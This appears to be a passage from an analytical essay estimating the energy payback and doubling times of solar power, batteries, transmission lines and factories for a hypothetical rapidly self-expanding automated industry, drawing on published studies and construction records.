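| Solar plant alone | 7,200 | 6,120 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| With grid | 8,600 | 6,120 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| With grid and batteries, lower figure | 10,300 | 5,750 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| With grid and batteries, upper figure | 13,600 | 5,750 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Binder's estimate of 1.6 years, based on input-output tables, falls within this range. The battery rows may overstate the payback time for an industry that can stop some of its machines at night, although idle machines also took energy to build.

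Beck is much more pessimistic about batteries. He calculates that a solar fleet returns 10.7 to 16 times its embodied energy without storage, 7.1 to 12.5 times with one hour of batteries, and only 0.7 to 2.3 times with 24 hours. A value below 1 means the system never returns the energy invested in it. But the results are consistent with a battery of 24 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of panels, and a kilowatt of panels in Central Europe generates only about 3 kilowatt-hours a day. The "24-hour" battery would therefore hold about eight days of average output. Beck also includes replacement batteries over 30 years, which hardly matter to a fleet that doubles every year or two.

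Seasons are a harder problem than nights. In Central Europe, the best month can yield five times as much solar electricity as the worst. Beck considers storing summer electricity as hydrogen, which returns about 35% of the energy put in. Beck calculates that supplying 20% of yearly demand from storage would take 2.4 times as many solar and wind plants as the region would need without storage. That seems high, because if no electricity went to waste outside storage, the plants would need to generate only about 1.4 times yearly demand. They would supply 80% of demand directly and put another 57% of demand (0.20 ÷ 0.35) through storage to supply the remaining 20%. Beck's higher figure includes a 25% reserve and assumes that only half of yearly generation is available to refill the stores.

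Unlike a country that has to heat its homes in January, an automated industry could avoid most of this by building in sunny places at low latitudes or by making less in winter.

### Wind, nuclear, gas and coal

The table gives rough estimates for other plants, based on the energy figures for steel and machinery and on rounded quantities of material for typical designs. It counts structural steel at 30 MJ/kg, machinery at 50, concrete at 1 and turbine blades at 100, all in delivered energy.

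| Plant | Structural steel (kg/kW) | Machinery (kg/kW) | Concrete (kg/kW) | Blades (kg/kW) | Average output (% of rated) | Payback (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 95 | 25 | 400 | 15 | 35 | 0.54 |
| Offshore wind | 250 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 45 | 0.74 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 60 | 200 | 0 | 90 | 0.11 |
| Coal | 0 | 50 | 160 | 0 | 60 | 0.14 |
| Gas | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0.08 |

These estimates use a short list of materials, so they probably miss some energy, such as fuel for the ships that install offshore turbines. The results for nuclear, coal and gas are still very close to those of Kessides and Wade. The onshore wind figure is far below their 3.39 years, but *Greenhouse gas and energy payback times for a wind turbine*, a study of a turbine in northeastern Brazil, also found a payback time of about half a year.

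Gas, coal and nuclear plants repay their construction energy within two months because they produce a lot of power per tonne of metal and run most of the time. But the table excludes the energy used to supply fuel. In the IEA PVPS example, mining and delivering coal takes about a quarter as much energy as the plant generates, which would raise coal's payback time from 0.14 to 0.19 years. A growing fleet would also need new mines, wells and pipelines. Even so, if a plant takes four years to build and two months to repay its energy, the fleet's growth is limited almost entirely by construction time.

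### Did the solar industry use more energy than it produced?

Solar power had an energy payback time of four years in 1999. At that payback time, growing the solar fleet by 28% a year would use up its entire output, and the industry often grew faster than that.

Dale and Benson (2013), in *Energy Balance of the Global Photovoltaic (PV) Industry*, combined estimates of the energy needed to make panels with data on how much the world's panels generated. They found that the industry was a net consumer of electricity in 2010. They judged it more likely than not that the industry had become a net producer by 2012, and expected it to make up its earlier deficits before 2020.

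Louwen and colleagues (2016), in *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance after 40 years of photovoltaics development*, studied solar power's growth from the 1970s to 2015, when capacity reached 230 gigawatts. They found that each doubling of capacity had cut the energy needed to make a system by 12 to 13%. They estimated that total energy output overtook total energy invested between 1997 and 2018, depending on how well the older panels performed and on uncertainties in the model.

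Since then the industry has moved well into energy surplus. Philipps and Warmuth put market growth at about 27% a year. If installed capacity grows at that rate and the payback time is one year, building new panels takes about 24% of the fleet's output. With the 1.4-year payback time that includes the grid, it takes about a third. The industry could grow several times faster before it ran an energy deficit again, so something other than energy must be limiting its growth.

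### Is a one-year payback a hard limit?

One reader of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argued in the online comments that energy payback sets a hard limit on how fast a solar-powered factory could copy itself. The reader cited a review that put solar payback at one to four years, depending on the type of panel. Since the factory has to make all the panels its copy will need, copying would take at least a year on this view. The reader added that aluminum smelters and chip factories cannot tolerate long shutdowns, and that copying would take years once storage and the energy to build the factory itself were included.

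The premise is sound, but the arithmetic is wrong, because a fleet that reinvests continuously doubles in 0.69 of its payback time. A payback time of one to four years therefore allows a doubling in about 0.7 to 2.8 years, not counting lead time. The commenter's point about storage is a better reason to expect doubling to take more than a year, since batteries and the grid raise the Kansas plant's energy-limited doubling time from 0.8 years to between 1.2 and 1.6 years.

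Another reader replied that the limit applies only to current solar technology. The reader argued that no physical law requires the payback time to be a year rather than a day or two, and gave the example of duckweed, a floating plant that can double that quickly.

The reply is right about the year. The thermodynamic minimum for the silicon, aluminum and steel in the Kansas plant is about 650 MJ per kilowatt, which the plant generates in 39 days. Repaying the energy in a day or two would take a different kind of power plant, with far less material. Duckweed grows quickly because it contains so little material. A mat might have 50 grams of dry matter per square meter, or about 1 MJ of chemical energy, while the Kansas plant has nearly 1,500 MJ of embodied energy per square meter of panel.

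The first commenter mostly accepted this, but pointed out that efficiency cannot rise much further, so nearly all of the improvement would have to come from panels that take less energy to make. A simple silicon cell can convert at most about a third of sunlight, and commercial panels already convert nearly a quarter. The commenter expected fragility to set the limit, because a panel that cannot survive a windstorm is useless. That fits the Kansas inventory, where panel assembly and the steel tracker account for 57% of the delivered energy, and much of that material supports the cells and protects them from the weather.

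## Solar power designed for fast reproduction

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* describes a solar power system designed solely to multiply quickly, with as little embodied energy as possible. Today's panels last 25 years or more, but a fleet that doubles every few weeks gains little from such long lifetimes. Binder therefore designs every part to last one year and to be as light as possible. The design, which Binder developed with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.7, has not been built.

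### Why mass matters more than material

For any panel,

*payback time = mass per square meter × energy per kilogram ÷ average power per square meter*

The layers in Binder's panel vary much more in thickness than the materials do in energy per kilogram. The layers range from 25 nanometers to 50 micrometers thick, a factor of 2,000. The materials take from 13 MJ/kg for steel to 200 MJ/kg for aluminum oxide, a factor of 15.

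The Kansas plant's panels contain nearly 10 kg of glass and aluminum per square meter, while Binder's whole panel weighs 100 grams. Per kilogram, the Kansas panels embody only about twice as much energy as Binder's, so nearly all the energy saving comes from using less material.

### The panel

Binder's panel is a plastic film, less than a tenth of a millimeter thick, that machines roll out over the ground and staple down. Two layers of perovskite turn light into electricity. Perovskites are a family of crystals, and the ones in this panel contain lead, tin and iodine. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one absorbs the near-infrared light that passes through, an arrangement called a tandem cell. Perovskite absorbs light so strongly that a layer half a micrometer thick, about 1/300 the thickness of a silicon wafer, captures about 99% of the light it can use.

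| Part | Mass (g/m²) | Embodied energy (MJ/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic sheets and filler | 67.8 | 1.90 |
| Aluminum oxide moisture barriers | 6.0 | 1.20 |
| Two perovskite layers | 4.8 | 0.29 |
| Contacts, hard coating and other thin layers | 9.9 | 0.22 |
| Steel staples | 11.0 | 0.14 |
| Forming and laminating the film | – | 0.32 |
| **Total** | **99.5** | **4.1** |

A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square meter over day and night. Binder assumes that the panel converts 25% of this and that dust, heat and wiring losses take a fifth of the output, which leaves 40 watts. At that rate, each square meter of panel generates as much energy as it took to make, 4.1 MJ, in 1.2 days.

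### Cables, converters, power lines and storage

Each hectare of film has a converter at its center. Copper cables bring in the current at 1,500 volts, and the converter raises the voltage for transmission. Per square meter of panel, the cables weigh 13 grams and embody 0.5 MJ, and the converter weighs 30 grams and embodies 1.4 MJ. With these parts included, a system next to its users takes 1.7 days to generate as much energy as was used to make it.

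Distance adds much more. For a line with two conductors, the fraction of the power lost is

*loss = ρdP ÷ (2AV²)*

where *ρ* is the resistivity of the metal, *d* the distance, *P* the power, *A* the cross-section of each conductor and *V* its voltage relative to the ground. For the same loss, doubling the voltage therefore cuts the cross-section of each conductor to a quarter, but the towers have to be taller and heavier. Binder settles on 500,000 volts, with aluminum conductors on steel towers. The line embodies 0.44 MJ per kilowatt for each kilometer and loses about 10% of its power over 1,000 km.

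Binder uses iron-air batteries to supply power at night. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging lets the iron rust in air. Enough battery capacity to deliver 1 MJ takes 628 grams of material and 3.8 MJ of embodied energy. Of that material, 480 grams is ore, which takes very little energy to mine. More than a third of the embodied energy goes into the first charge, which has to remove extra oxygen from the ore. The battery returns only about 55% of the electricity it takes in, so the system needs about 35% more panels than it would without storage.

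### From one day to ten

With a 1,000 km line and about 12 hours of storage, the whole system embodies 0.90 MJ per watt delivered. The line accounts for 5.8 days of the payback time, storage for 2.0, panels for 1.8, and cables and converters for 0.8. The total is 10.4 days. Binder's results for other distances are:

| Distance (km) | No storage, current energy use (days) | No storage, thermodynamic minimum (days) | With storage, current energy use (days) | With storage, thermodynamic minimum (days) |
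|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 12.3 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 | 43.1 | 15.3 | 28.4 | 9.9 |

Storage shortens the payback time when power is sent over long distances because it evens out the current. Without storage, the line carries nothing at night and a large peak at noon, so it needs 2.5 times as much aluminum to keep losses the same.

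The 3.4 days are calculated from the same masses, with each material at its thermodynamic minimum energy. No factory could reach this, because the calculation includes practically no energy for depositing the thin layers. A lighter design would have a lower minimum, so 3.4 days isn't a limit on solar power in general.

An industry could avoid much of the transmission line by building its smelters near the panels. Sending the 25 MJ for a kilogram of steel over 1,000 km of line loses nearly 3 MJ. Moving the ore for that kilogram the same distance by rail takes about 0.5 MJ, at Binder's figure of 0.3 MJ per tonne-kilometer.

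### Are the energy figures too low?

Most of the design's figures seem to be for delivered energy, whereas Binder's chart of 123 materials counts primary energy. For aluminum, the design uses 76 MJ/kg, which is close to the 80 MJ/kg of delivered energy that smelters need today and less than half the primary figure of 174 MJ/kg. Dividing primary energy by electric output would overstate the payback time and so leave a margin of safety, but the design's figures seem to leave little or no such margin.

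Some of these energy figures look low. Those for steel and the converter's silicon switches are well below the earlier estimates for typical steel and for the voltage converters on an A100 card. The 28 MJ/kg for plastic cannot include the energy in the oil it is made from, because burning a kilogram of polyethylene releases about 46 MJ. A growth calculation should count that oil, since the industry could have used it as fuel. Binder assumes at most 200 MJ/kg for the oxide layers, but slow deposition from vapor can take around 1,000 MJ/kg, as Gutowski and Sekulic found for silicon.

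| Item | Binder's figure (MJ/kg) | Higher figure (MJ/kg) | Added payback at 1,000 km with storage (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 25 | 2.4 |
| Silicon switches | 66 | 1,700 | 2.9 |
| Plastic in the panel | 28 | 74 | 1.4 |
| Deposited oxide layers | 30–200 | 1,000 | 2.7 |

With all four changes, the payback time nearly doubles, to about 20 days. The higher figures for switches and oxides are probably too pessimistic for equipment designed for mass production. Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously but thinks a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust, because the energy is spread over many parts. The ten-day estimate seems right to within a factor of two, provided the parts work at these masses.

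### How efficient are perovskite tandems?

The assumed efficiency of 25% now looks reasonable for small panels. *Stabilising interconnecting layers for all-perovskite tandem photovoltaics*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, reports a certified 30.19% for a cell and up to 25.0% for an 11 cm² module. Hairen Tan's team at Nanjing University has since reached a certified 26.2% on 65 cm², about the size of a playing card, according to a 2026 notice from China's national science foundation (NSFC), *Chinese Researchers Achieve Record Efficiency for Large-Area All-Perovskite Tandem Solar Modules*.

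Panels on plastic film are less efficient. Perovskite-Info's *New in situ coating strategy helps improve the performance of flexible all-perovskite* reports a certified efficiency of 23.0% for a 20 cm² flexible tandem module. Tan's company, Renshine Solar, makes 1.2 by 0.6 meter flexible modules with 20% efficiency, according to pv magazine Australia's *Renshine Solar hits 27.5% efficiency for flexible all-perovskite solar cell* (2025). Assuming 20% efficiency instead of 25% would add less than a day to the 10.4 days.

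The lower layer is harder to make. Wen, Hu and colleagues explain in *Present Status and Future Opportunities of All-Perovskite Tandem Photovoltaics* that its tin makes it crystallize so quickly that factories struggle to coat large areas evenly. They also say the layer usually has to be more than 1 micrometer thick, twice what Binder assumes. The extra half micrometer would add only 4% to the panel's embodied energy, but it would require roughly 50% more iodine.

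### Would the film last a year?

A site that averages 200 watts of sunlight per square meter gets the equivalent of about 1,750 hours of full sun a year. Most laboratory tests of all-perovskite tandems are shorter than this. The cells made by Wang and colleagues kept 90% of their efficiency for 770 hours of continuous light at 45°C, 530 hours at 65°C and 220 hours at 85°C. *Highly stable all-perovskite tandem solar cells with targeted conversion of tin–lead surfaces* (2026) reports 90.3% retention after 500 hours of combined light and heat. The best result in the review by Wen and colleagues was 96% after more than 1,000 hours.

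Solar cells degrade more slowly in real weather than under constant light at 85°C. *Modelling and predicting real-world lifetime of perovskite–silicon tandem solar cells* (Orooji, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difference for cells with perovskite on top of silicon. In its model, a cell whose total output falls 10% short of an undegraded cell's after 1,400 hours in the laboratory takes about 26 months to do so in Phoenix. If the cells tested by Wang and colleagues decline steadily, their total output at 85°C would be 10% short after about 440 hours, which corresponds to eight months in Phoenix. This is only a rough guide, because the model includes damage from light and heat but not from moisture or oxygen, and tin reacts even with traces of oxygen.

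Outdoor tests have given mixed results:

- Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Report on the relevance of perovskite module outdoor ageing performance*, ran 20 modules in eastern China for three years, and their efficiency fell by only 2.83%. Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer.
- *Outdoor Measurements of Perovskite Modules* (2026) followed two modules in northern Italy for a year. One lost about 3 percentage points of efficiency, which is 15 to 20% of its output if it started between 15 and 20%. The other did so much worse that the researchers left it out of further analysis.
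- Small modules in Cyprus kept 78% of their efficiency after one year, according to Imec (2025).
- Six full-size perovskite-silicon modules in Berlin ran stably for a year, as *Learnings from Long-Term Outdoor Monitoring of (Lab- and Industry-scale) Perovskite-Based Solar Cells* reports.

None of these tests used Binder's film, and the best evidence that perovskite can last outdoors comes from panels far too heavy for this design. The Chinese and Italian modules had one perovskite layer instead of two, and glass on both sides. The Chinese modules used two 3.2 mm sheets of tempered glass, which together weigh 16 kg per square meter, 160 times as much as Binder's entire panel. At about 15 MJ/kg, that glass embodies 240 MJ per square meter, which a 40-watt panel would take 69 days to generate.

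Even if every part of the system failed after 30 days, a fleet with a payback time of 10.4 days would grow only about 7% more slowly, according to the growth equation with a fixed plant life. Panels that last eight months would therefore be more than good enough while the fleet kept doubling. The design would fail only if the film lost most of its output within days or weeks, for instance because water got through the barriers.

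### Wind and hail

A wind of 20 meters per second exerts about 240 newtons on each square meter it hits head-on. Air passing over a flat film mostly lifts it, and if the suction is a tenth of that pressure, it is about 25 times the film's weight, so the staples must hold the film down. Binder allows 11 grams of steel per square meter, enough for one staple made from 20 cm of wire 3 mm thick. That may be enough in firm soil, but probably not in sand or in a severe storm, when a wind twice as fast would pull four times as hard. Using five times as much steel would add only about six hours to the energy payback time of the whole system.

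Hail damage is harder to assess because there seem to be no published hail tests on a film this thin. Perovskite-Info reports that flexible modules with one perovskite layer kept 97.2% of their efficiency after 10,000 bends around a 10 mm radius, which stretches the film by 1%. A hailstone might stretch the film by more than that in one spot and crack the oxide barrier, which is about a micrometer thick on each side.

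Replacing damaged film takes little energy. Even if storms destroyed every panel once a month, making new ones would use about 6% of the system's output. The larger burden would be the robots and factory capacity needed to replace them so often.

### The life of iron-air cells

Binder's largest unproven assumption about storage concerns the catalyst that helps the cell take in oxygen from the air. The catalyst contains iron, nitrogen and carbon, and researchers have shown that it works for hundreds of hours, but not for a year. A simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50% and add only about four hours to the payback time. Alternatively, the owners could replace the catalyst and its carbon backing every month, which would use about 0.5% of the system's output.

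The design also requires a large share of the iron, about 86%, to react in every full cycle, because 480 grams of pure iron ore could deliver at most 1.16 MJ at 1.0 volt. If only half reacted, the extra ore and the longer first charge would add roughly half a day to the payback time. Either problem would therefore affect the system's reliability more than its energy balance.

### Replacement, waste and scarce elements

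Once the fleet stopped growing, yearly replacement would use 10.4 days of its output, or about 3% of the annual total. Waste would be a bigger problem. A fleet that delivered 18 terawatts, close to the world's present energy supply, would cover about 680,000 square kilometers, nearly the area of Texas. It would produce about 46 million tonnes of waste plastic and 1.1 million tonnes of waste lead each year. Rain could wash some of the lead out of torn film, so owners would have to collect the film promptly.

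Binder compares the materials in the 1,000 km design with reserves (deposits that miners could profitably work today) and resources (a wider estimate of what exists). All figures are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW (all land) | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | – |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
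| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | – |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |

Cesium and iodine reserves would run out at 60 to 70 terawatts, less than two doublings above 18 terawatts. Binder suggests getting iodine from seawater, which contains about 0.06 grams per cubic meter. The system needs 0.09 grams of iodine per watt, so each watt would require about 1.5 cubic meters of seawater. Lifting that much water 10 meters takes 0.15 MJ, which would add nearly two days to the payback time, not counting the energy needed to extract the iodine.

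Binder expects designs without cesium to be possible, and they already exist. Wen and colleagues describe a tandem with 26.3% efficiency whose lower layer contains no cesium. But they report that adding cesium makes this layer more resistant to heat, so leaving it out might shorten the panel's life.

Tin and nickel reserves would run out at about 500 terawatts. The table implies that copper reserves would run out at about 1,100 terawatts and copper resources at about 1,700, when panels would cover less than a third of the land. Binder, however, writes that copper would become scarce only after panels covered most of the land.

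These quantities are for building the fleet once. An 18-terawatt fleet that had to be replaced every year would exhaust the world's iodine reserves in about four years unless the iodine was recovered from old film. Recycling would therefore matter much more after growth ended than during it.

### A heavier panel or lithium-ion storage

If the panel needed five times the mass to survive outdoors and its energy per kilogram stayed the same, the payback time would rise from 10.4 days to 17.5. The increase is less than fivefold because most of the embodied energy is in the line and the batteries.

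The choice of storage makes a larger difference. The estimate for a humanoid's lithium-ion battery was 570 MJ of delivered energy per kilowatt-hour, or 158 MJ per MJ stored, about 40 times Binder's figure for iron-air. Lithium-ion cells weigh only two and a half times as much per MJ stored as iron-air cells, but factories have to refine and process nearly all of their material, while iron-air cells consist mainly of ore. Twelve hours of lithium-ion storage would take 6.8 MJ per watt, compared with 0.17 for iron-air. The system would need fewer panels because lithium-ion cells waste less electricity, but this hardly affects the total.

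The table applies these changes to the 1,000 km design. It leaves out lead time and the energy needed to build factories.

| Design | Payback (days) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's design | 10.4 | 7 |
| No storage | 12.3 | 9 |
| Panel with five times the mass | 17.5 | 12 |
| One sheet of glass, 1 mm thick | 27 | 19 |
| Lithium-ion storage, 570 MJ per kilowatt-hour | 87 | 60 |
| Lithium-ion storage and five times the panel mass | 93 | 64 |
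| Two sheets of glass, 3.2 mm thick | 115 | 80 |
| Lithium-ion storage, 1,670 MJ per kilowatt-hour | 240 | 166 |

The highest lithium-ion figure is the upper end of Beck's range. If iron-air cells proved impractical, shutting down at night would be better for the power system alone than building lithium-ion batteries on this scale. However, idle factories would take longer to recover the energy used to build them. Even the slowest case in the table still recovers its energy in eight months, compared with 2.4 years for the Kansas plant with its grid connection and the same kind of battery.

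## Energy in the factories and delays in the supply chain

Binder's solar film, with its power line and batteries, has a payback time of 10.4 days. That figure includes the energy that smelters, mills and other factories use to make the parts, but not the energy used to build those factories. Leaving that out makes little difference in an ordinary industry.

The factory breakeven time is how long a factory must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. If this time is 38 days, Binder's figure for today's aluminum industry, and the factory runs for 30 years, then building it adds only about 0.3% to the energy embodied in each kilogram it makes.

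A fast-growing industry can't spread that energy over decades of output, because most of its factories are new. When the number of factories grows exponentially at a rate λ, their average age is 1/λ. In an industry that doubles every 13 days, the average factory is 19 days old. If such factories took 38 days to break even, building them would have used twice as much energy as had passed through them so far.

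### Adding factories to the payback time

Suppose an industry's factories embody *K* joules and use *F* joules a day, so their breakeven time *b* is K/F. To grow at a rate λ, the industry has to add λK joules' worth of new factories each day. For every joule the factories use, another λb joules must go into building more of them.

Making a solar power system takes many steps. If the direct energy for one step adds *t* days to the payback time, and its factory has a breakeven time b, the step's full contribution is *t(1 + λb)*. Adding up all the steps gives a payback time of A + λB, where *A* is the sum of all the t's and *B* is the sum of all the products t × b. The growth rate is one divided by the payback time, so

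*Aλ + Bλ² = 1*

and the positive solution is

*λ = [−A + √(A² + 4B)] ÷ 2B*

For the 1,000 km design with storage, Binder estimates that A is 10.4 days and B is 154 days². The square root is then 26.9 days, and λ is 16.5 ÷ 308, or 0.054 per day (about 20 per year). At that rate, industry would double every 13 days instead of every 7. The full payback time is nearly 19 days, and factories account for a little over 8 days of it.

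### An aluminum cell that breaks even in 16 days

To estimate B, Binder had Claude Opus 4.8 design the lightest plant that could carry out each of 36 steps and last a year. The aluminum cell, for example, is a steel shell on a concrete pad, with carbon blocks that carry current through molten salt. It embodies 2,630 GJ, or 2.6 terajoules (TJ). The carbon blocks account for 1,570 GJ of this, the steel for 360 and the aluminum conductors for 327.

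The cell makes about 810 tonnes of aluminum a year. At 76 MJ/kg, that metal embodies about 62 TJ, so the breakeven time is

*2.6 TJ ÷ 62 TJ per year = 0.042 years, or about 16 days*

The assumed output is modest. *Commissioning and Start-up of Alba Line 6 Project* (Habib and Riverin, 2019) gives a design output of 3,501 kg a day for each cell in a new line at Bahrain's Alba smelter, or nearly 1,280 tonnes a year. The inventory is more open to question because it omits the building, the cranes and the equipment that cleans the cells' exhaust gas, all of which Alba needed.

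The ten steps below make up nearly 90% of B. The last column gives Binder's estimate of the breakeven time in the most similar US industry. Binder bases this estimate on input-output tables for 2017 and assumes that factories are electrified and run at emergency levels of utilization.

| Step | Direct payback, t (days) | Breakeven, b (days) | t × b (days²) | Breakeven in today's industry (days) |
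|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smelting aluminum | 2.97 | 16 | 46.1 | 38 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 28.9 | 84 |
| Making silicon switches | 0.12 | 151 | 17.3 | 235 |
| Smelting and refining copper | 0.38 | 21 | 7.9 | 72 |
| Making the battery catalyst | 0.05 | 150 | 7.5 | 103 |
| Local transport | 0.18 | 38 | 6.6 | 732 |
| Installing the system | 0.03 | 242 | 6.0 | 68 |
| Making battery coolers | 0.19 | 28 | 5.2 | 88 |
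| Assembling batteries | 0.13 | 40 | 5.0 | 42 |
| Refining nickel | 0.41 | 12 | 4.9 | 72 |
| All other steps | 5.59 | – | 18.4 | – |
| **Total** | **10.4** | **15 (average)** | **154** | – |

Aluminum leads the list because smelters use so much energy, even though each cell soon uses as much as it took to build. Silicon switches, by contrast, take about 1% of the direct energy but account for 11% of B because their factories are so elaborate.

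### Growth with today's factories

Relative to the energy they handle, most of today's plants are one to six times as heavy as the designed ones. The difference is largest for transport, a factor of 19, because today's trucks are idle much of the time and Binder's would run around the clock. The designed machines for installing the system are heavier than today's because human crews now do much of that work.

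With today's breakeven times for these ten steps in the equation, B rises from 154 to about 409 days squared, and the doubling time rises from 13 days to 18. Binder also did the whole calculation with the input-output tables, assuming today's factories throughout the supply chain, and got a doubling time of 32 days.

Much of the gap between 18 and 32 days probably comes from the factories that build factories. The quadratic equation counts the aluminum cell but not the steelworks that made its shell, so Binder treats the result as an upper limit on growth. If those earlier factories have the same average breakeven time *b*, and so do the ones that built them, each step's contribution becomes t(1 + λb + λ²b² + …). The sum then simplifies to

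*λ = 1/(A + b)*

This equation has the same form as the earlier one for machines that use all of an industry's power. With Binder's average of 15 days, doubling takes about 17 days instead of 13. With the average of 39 days calculated from today's figures for the ten steps, doubling takes 34 days, close to the input-output result.

In this version, factories add 0.693 × b to the doubling time, regardless of the power system's payback time. Today's factories would add about 27 days. That is little compared with the Kansas solar plant's energy-limited doubling time of nearly 10 months, but it is almost four times the 7 days that Binder's power system would otherwise take to double.

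### What a delay costs

A joule spent *L* days before a plant starts up counts as much as exp(λL) joules spent on the day it starts, as with a power plant's lead time. When λ is 20 per year, a 30-day delay multiplies the energy counted by five. When λ is 1 per year, the same delay adds only 9%, which helps explain why Binder finds a doubling time of well under two years for the whole economy even after including construction delays.

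Binder first estimates how long the physical steps would take if all the factories stood next to one another and no material waited. Most steps take hours. Copper and nickel refining take the longest, at about a week each, because a stronger current would make the metal grow as needles instead of smooth plates. But those metals account for only about 4% of the system's energy. About two-thirds of the energy is delayed only one or two days, mainly until machines install the equipment and the sun rises.

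The average delay, weighted by energy, is 2.4 days. Before factories are included, this lengthens the doubling time from 7.2 days to 8.7.

Materials pass through two or three transport links between the mine and the solar field, so a ten-day wait at each link would add 20 to 30 days. Binder expects most waits to be under a day with good planning. Even with a 12-day wait at every link, the doubling time in Binder's calculation stays within about a month.

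The factories also take time to build. Claude estimates that each plant's materials take a day or two to produce and the plant takes a week or two to assemble. Furnaces and smelting cells then need one to two weeks to warm up, because their brick linings crack if they heat too quickly. Most plants take two to three weeks in total, and the hottest take up to five. Binder assumes that builders use the energy evenly over that time.

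| Design | Doubling time, direct energy only (days) | With factories (days) | With factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to its users, no storage | 1.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Next to its users, with storage | 3.0 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 8.5 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 7.2 | 13 | 16 |

For a system next to its users, factories and delays matter far more than the panels. They also strengthen the case for storage over long distances, because factories that stop at night have to be larger to make the same amount.

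### How long real factories take to build

No smelter on record has been built in close to five weeks. Alba's new line took 24 months from the go-ahead to the first metal, which Habib and Riverin describe as six months faster than the industry standard. The last of its 424 cells started up about seven months after the first. The board had approved the project a year and a half before the go-ahead, and the line was built on the site of an existing smelter.

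A smelter on a new site can take longer. Gulf News' *Sohar Aluminium starts production* reports that a smelter in Oman took three years to plan and build before it produced its first metal. Dominikus's (2024) *China Minmetals begins installation phase of KAI aluminum smelter* reports that equipment installation began around September 2024 at a 500,000-tonne smelter in Indonesia. Its owners began commissioning it 14 months later, and AlCircle reported that they expected full output after another 11 months, in October 2026.

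A single cell starts up much faster than a whole smelter. An Iranian attack in March 2026 forced an emergency shutdown of the Al Taweelah smelter in Abu Dhabi. Mishra (2026) reports that each cell takes about a week to stabilize after a restart, which fits Binder's allowance for warming up. By late August, only 315 of the smelter's 1,262 cells were running again. About 1,000 people were working on the recovery, and the owner expected full output in early 2027, according to Kitco's *EGA restarts quarter of Al Taweelah smelter after Iran attack* (2026).

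The Abu Dhabi crews restarted an average of three to four cells a day from late May. Alba's crews averaged 3.9 a day on the new line while start-ups were under way, with a peak of eight. On an earlier line, Alba planned for four a day and started the last cell after 77 days, which it claimed as a world record, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Bahrain's Alba and Bechtel Commission $1.7 Billion Aluminum Potline in Record Time* (2005). The chemistry of a cell doesn't stop more crews from working on more cells at once, so plentiful robots could probably shorten this stage a great deal.

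Better scheduling could also reduce the amount of embodied energy that sits idle during the remaining delay. Alba's builders began sealing cathodes, the carbon blocks at the bottom of the cells, more than ten months before the first cell started, according to the company's list of milestones in Zawya (2019). Carbon blocks account for 60% of the energy embodied in Binder's cell, so an industry short of energy would install them as late as possible.

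Chip factories are about as slow to build as smelters. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, found that about 635 chip factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production. This excludes the time needed for permits before construction. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, which VerWey attributes partly to slow permitting.

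Rules and local practice clearly affect construction time, but removing them would not cut it to weeks. Semiconductor Digest reports that a very large chip factory in Taiwan, where builders are among the fastest, still took about 20 months. Such a factory can hold 2,000 machines, each with an average of 50 connections for supplies such as power, gases and water. Binder's silicon switches are much simpler than advanced chips, so their factories should be quicker to build, but it is hard to say by how much.

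Factories that mostly assemble things take less time to build. Tesla (2019) reported that it built its Shanghai car factory in 10 months. Its battery factory there made its first product nine months after the company acquired the land, according to the local Lin-gang government.

The builders in these records used human crews, had limited budgets, and would have gained little by finishing in a month, so the records don't prove that a month is impossible. But Binder's five-week aluminum cell would be built about 20 times faster than Alba's line, and a three-week chip factory more than 30 times faster than the average. The build times are the least well-supported numbers in the calculation.

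### When delay matters more than energy

The effect of slower construction can be estimated by adding both kinds of delay to the quadratic equation. If *L* is the average delay in the supply chain and *M* is the time it takes to build a factory,

*exp(λL) × [Aλ + Bλ² × (exp(λM) − 1)/(λM)] = 1*

Builders use the energy that goes into a factory during the M days before it opens. The last fraction in the equation is the average of exp(λ*s*) as *s*, the time between using the energy and opening the factory, runs from 0 to M. With L at 2.4 days and M at three weeks, the equation gives Binder's result of 16 days. The table shows the results if every factory takes longer to build. Its third column assumes a design that needs half as much of every material, which halves both A and B.

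| Time to build each factory | Doubling time (days) | Doubling time with half the materials (days) | Factories under construction per working factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delays of any kind | 13 | 8 | 0 |
| Three weeks | 16 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Six months | 34 | 29 | 42 |
| Two years | 81 | 74 | 500 |

Delay starts to matter more than energy when factories take about three and a half months to build. The doubling time is then 26 days, twice as long as with no delays. If construction takes two years, halving the materials shortens the doubling time by only 9%, compared with 37% when there are no delays. Such an industry would gain far more from faster construction than from lighter panels or more efficient smelters.

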